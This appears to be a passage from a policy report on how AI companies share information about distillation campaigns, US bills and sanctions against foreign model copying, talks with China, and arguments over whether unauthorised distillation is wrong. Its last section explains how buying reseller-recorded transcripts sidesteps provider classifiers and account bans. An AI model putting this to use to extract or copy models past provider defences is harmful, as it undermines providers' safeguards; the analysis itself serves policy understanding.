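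AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026 carried by Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to exchange information about distillation attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In November, OpenAI said it was sharing indicators of compromise with other model providers, according to Asianet Newsable.

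These accounts show that companies exchange information, but not how many campaigns the exchange has exposed. The best public sign of its value is that Anthropic used other companies' sightings to support some of its attributions in February.

### Why they don't share everything

Competition law is one obstacle, because it limits cooperation that rivals could use to fix prices or shut out a customer. Sharing a list of network addresses is unlikely to do either, but an agreement to refuse the same customers might look like a boycott. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, a second-hand account citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that the companies are unsure what existing antitrust guidance allows and would benefit from clearer government direction.

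Privacy concerns also limit what companies can share. The prompts that would help a competitor recognise a campaign may contain a customer's code or a stranger's medical history. Relayed requests are a particular problem because the people who wrote them didn't know they would reach Anthropic, let alone its competitors. Companies can avoid some of the risk by sharing a description of a prompt's structure instead of its text.

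Sharing warnings about accounts can also spread mistakes. If other providers copied a mistaken ban without checking the evidence, an honest customer could lose all its suppliers at once. A warning from another company therefore justifies investigating an account, but not closing it.

Rivalry can also discourage providers from cooperating. A provider that warns the others about a successful technique has to admit that it worked on its own model. Providers also earn revenue from distillation when the operator pays for access, and some of the paid traffic that Anthropic says it gave up may have gone to competitors. This revenue gives providers a reason to investigate such customers slowly, although having their models' capabilities copied could cost them much more later.

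A government-backed centre might solve some of these problems by giving companies legal protection and including businesses outside the Forum. According to The Slop, the Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Representative Bill Huizenga's April 2026 draft bill and a House China committee report also encouraged one, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

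### American measures and their status

The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings and advice. An April 2026 memo from the White House science office described foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. It also previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign organisations accountable, CNAS reports. The memo gave federal agencies a policy direction but did not make distillation a crime. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends that providers share intelligence, according to eSecurity Planet, but it has no legal force.

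Huizenga's bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. According to The Straits Times, the draft directed the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly query and copy American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, or using emergency economic powers under a 1977 law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it must also pass the full House and the Senate before it can become law. On 15 November, an opinion article in a student political magazine, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), was still urging Congress to pass it.

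In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides proposed a milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-model developers depend on. The bill was still a new proposal when he wrote on 22 October. If it passes, a shared definition would make companies' reports easier to compare.

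The administration could act without either bill. Just Security argues for using existing legal powers and increasing pressure in stages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. By mid-November, Hansen was still calling for those designations, which suggests the government had not yet made them.

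The threat of sanctions may already have changed one company's behaviour. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The newsletter cites a report by The Information that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. It also cites a different explanation from the Chinese outlet LatePost, that Zhang thought copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap with its rivals but would make it difficult to overtake them. The ban is therefore only limited evidence that such threats work.

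The American companies want different things from Congress. Anthropic wants it to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal and treat cases as seriously as breaches of chip export controls, AI Under Heaven reports. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, which would cover much more than distillation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In November, OpenAI called for closer coordination between developers, the companies that deploy their models and governments. Its president, Greg Brockman, had said in July that solving distillation was "ultimately" a technical question, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). He made the remark on the same day as Bessent's threat, while OpenAI was also pressing the government to act.

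### Talks with China

The July talks in Chengdu ended without concrete commitments. But Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft, so the two governments could in principle cooperate against stolen payment cards and credentials while still disagreeing about distillation. President Trump and President Xi were expected to meet at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times article, published the day before the summit, describes no agreement on the subject.

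Any agreement would face the same problem of definition as the American bills. If the two governments distinguished ordinary use from organised collection differently, each could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

### Is unauthorised distillation wrong?

Supporters of stronger action rely partly on OpenAI's safety argument that a student model can learn dangerous skills from a teacher model's harmless outputs without also learning its safeguards. Anthropic says its research suggests the same for biological and cyber capabilities. Most Chinese labs release their models' weights, so anyone could download such a model and remove any refusals its developer had added.

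This concern is serious, but its weight depends on how much distillation contributes to a lab's skills. If a lab would have developed the same skill on its own a month later, stopping the copying delays it by a month. Johnson reports that Whitesides thinks even that delay is worthwhile because it gives companies time to build safeguards. The safety argument also applies to an American developer that copies a model and leaves out the safeguards, but both House bills target organisations from particular countries.

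Supporters also argue that distillation undercuts limits on chip exports. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it lets developers reuse the result of one expensive query, according to The Straits Times. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and a Chinese team can train its own model on the answer. The same report notes that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. The chip limits may also encourage distillation. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good training data had led some labs to distil from Claude.

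Opponents reply that distillation is ordinary practice, and The Straits Times says it isn't illegal. Breaking a provider's terms is normally a contract dispute, but the fraud that the providers allege would be wrong even if nobody trained a model on the answers. It is unsettled whether training itself should be an offence when the developer got the outputs honestly. Anthropic has asked for a new law, which suggests that it doesn't think existing law clearly covers industrial-scale copying.

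A badly written law could also harm legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that such a law might criminalize ordinary academic testing or stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue to use it. Researchers who compare models may send thousands of questions and save every answer, as a lab does when collecting training data. A provider can see the collection but not how the answers are used afterwards. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026), from the same think tank, supports Huizenga's bill as a starting point but recommends changes to protect such research.

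The accusers' conduct and interests make their case harder to accept. Johnson notes that American AI companies face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. In *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, The Decoder is openly amused that these companies now complain of data theft. The comparison is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that unauthorised distillation is harmless.

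American companies would also profit from restrictions on cheaper rivals. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person cited by Hindustan Times. Any such estimate depends on how many customers would have paid for an American model without the cheaper one, which nobody can observe directly. The safety argument for restrictions could still be right, but companies that stand to gain this much are not neutral judges of it.

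### Conversations for sale

Even if providers cooperated perfectly, labs could still buy conversations that outside applications and routing services record. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included such transcripts.

A provider's API defences can't stop a lab from buying transcripts that a reseller has recorded. The original users ask questions for their own purposes, so a classifier has no extraction attempt to detect, and the lab doesn't need an account. Banning the reseller can stop new recordings, but the old ones remain on sale.

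A reseller with 10,000 customers who each have 50 exchanges a day could record 15 million exchanges in a month, more than the about 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. Many would be trivial or repetitive, but a buyer could select the useful ones.

Protecting the hidden reasoning lowers the value of these logs, because a buyer may get only the answers, summaries and tool-use steps. But Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries can be nearly as useful as full reasoning once the student model is trained further. Recorded coding sessions would also show how Claude responded when a program failed and the user asked for a fix.

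Action against this trade would have to target the people who record and sell the conversations. Providers can forbid this practice in their contracts with applications and routing services, and check whether those businesses comply. Privacy regulators could investigate services that sell users' conversations without their consent. It is less clear whether Huizenga's bill would help, because the draft targeted organisations that improperly query American models, and a lab can buy transcripts without querying the models itself.
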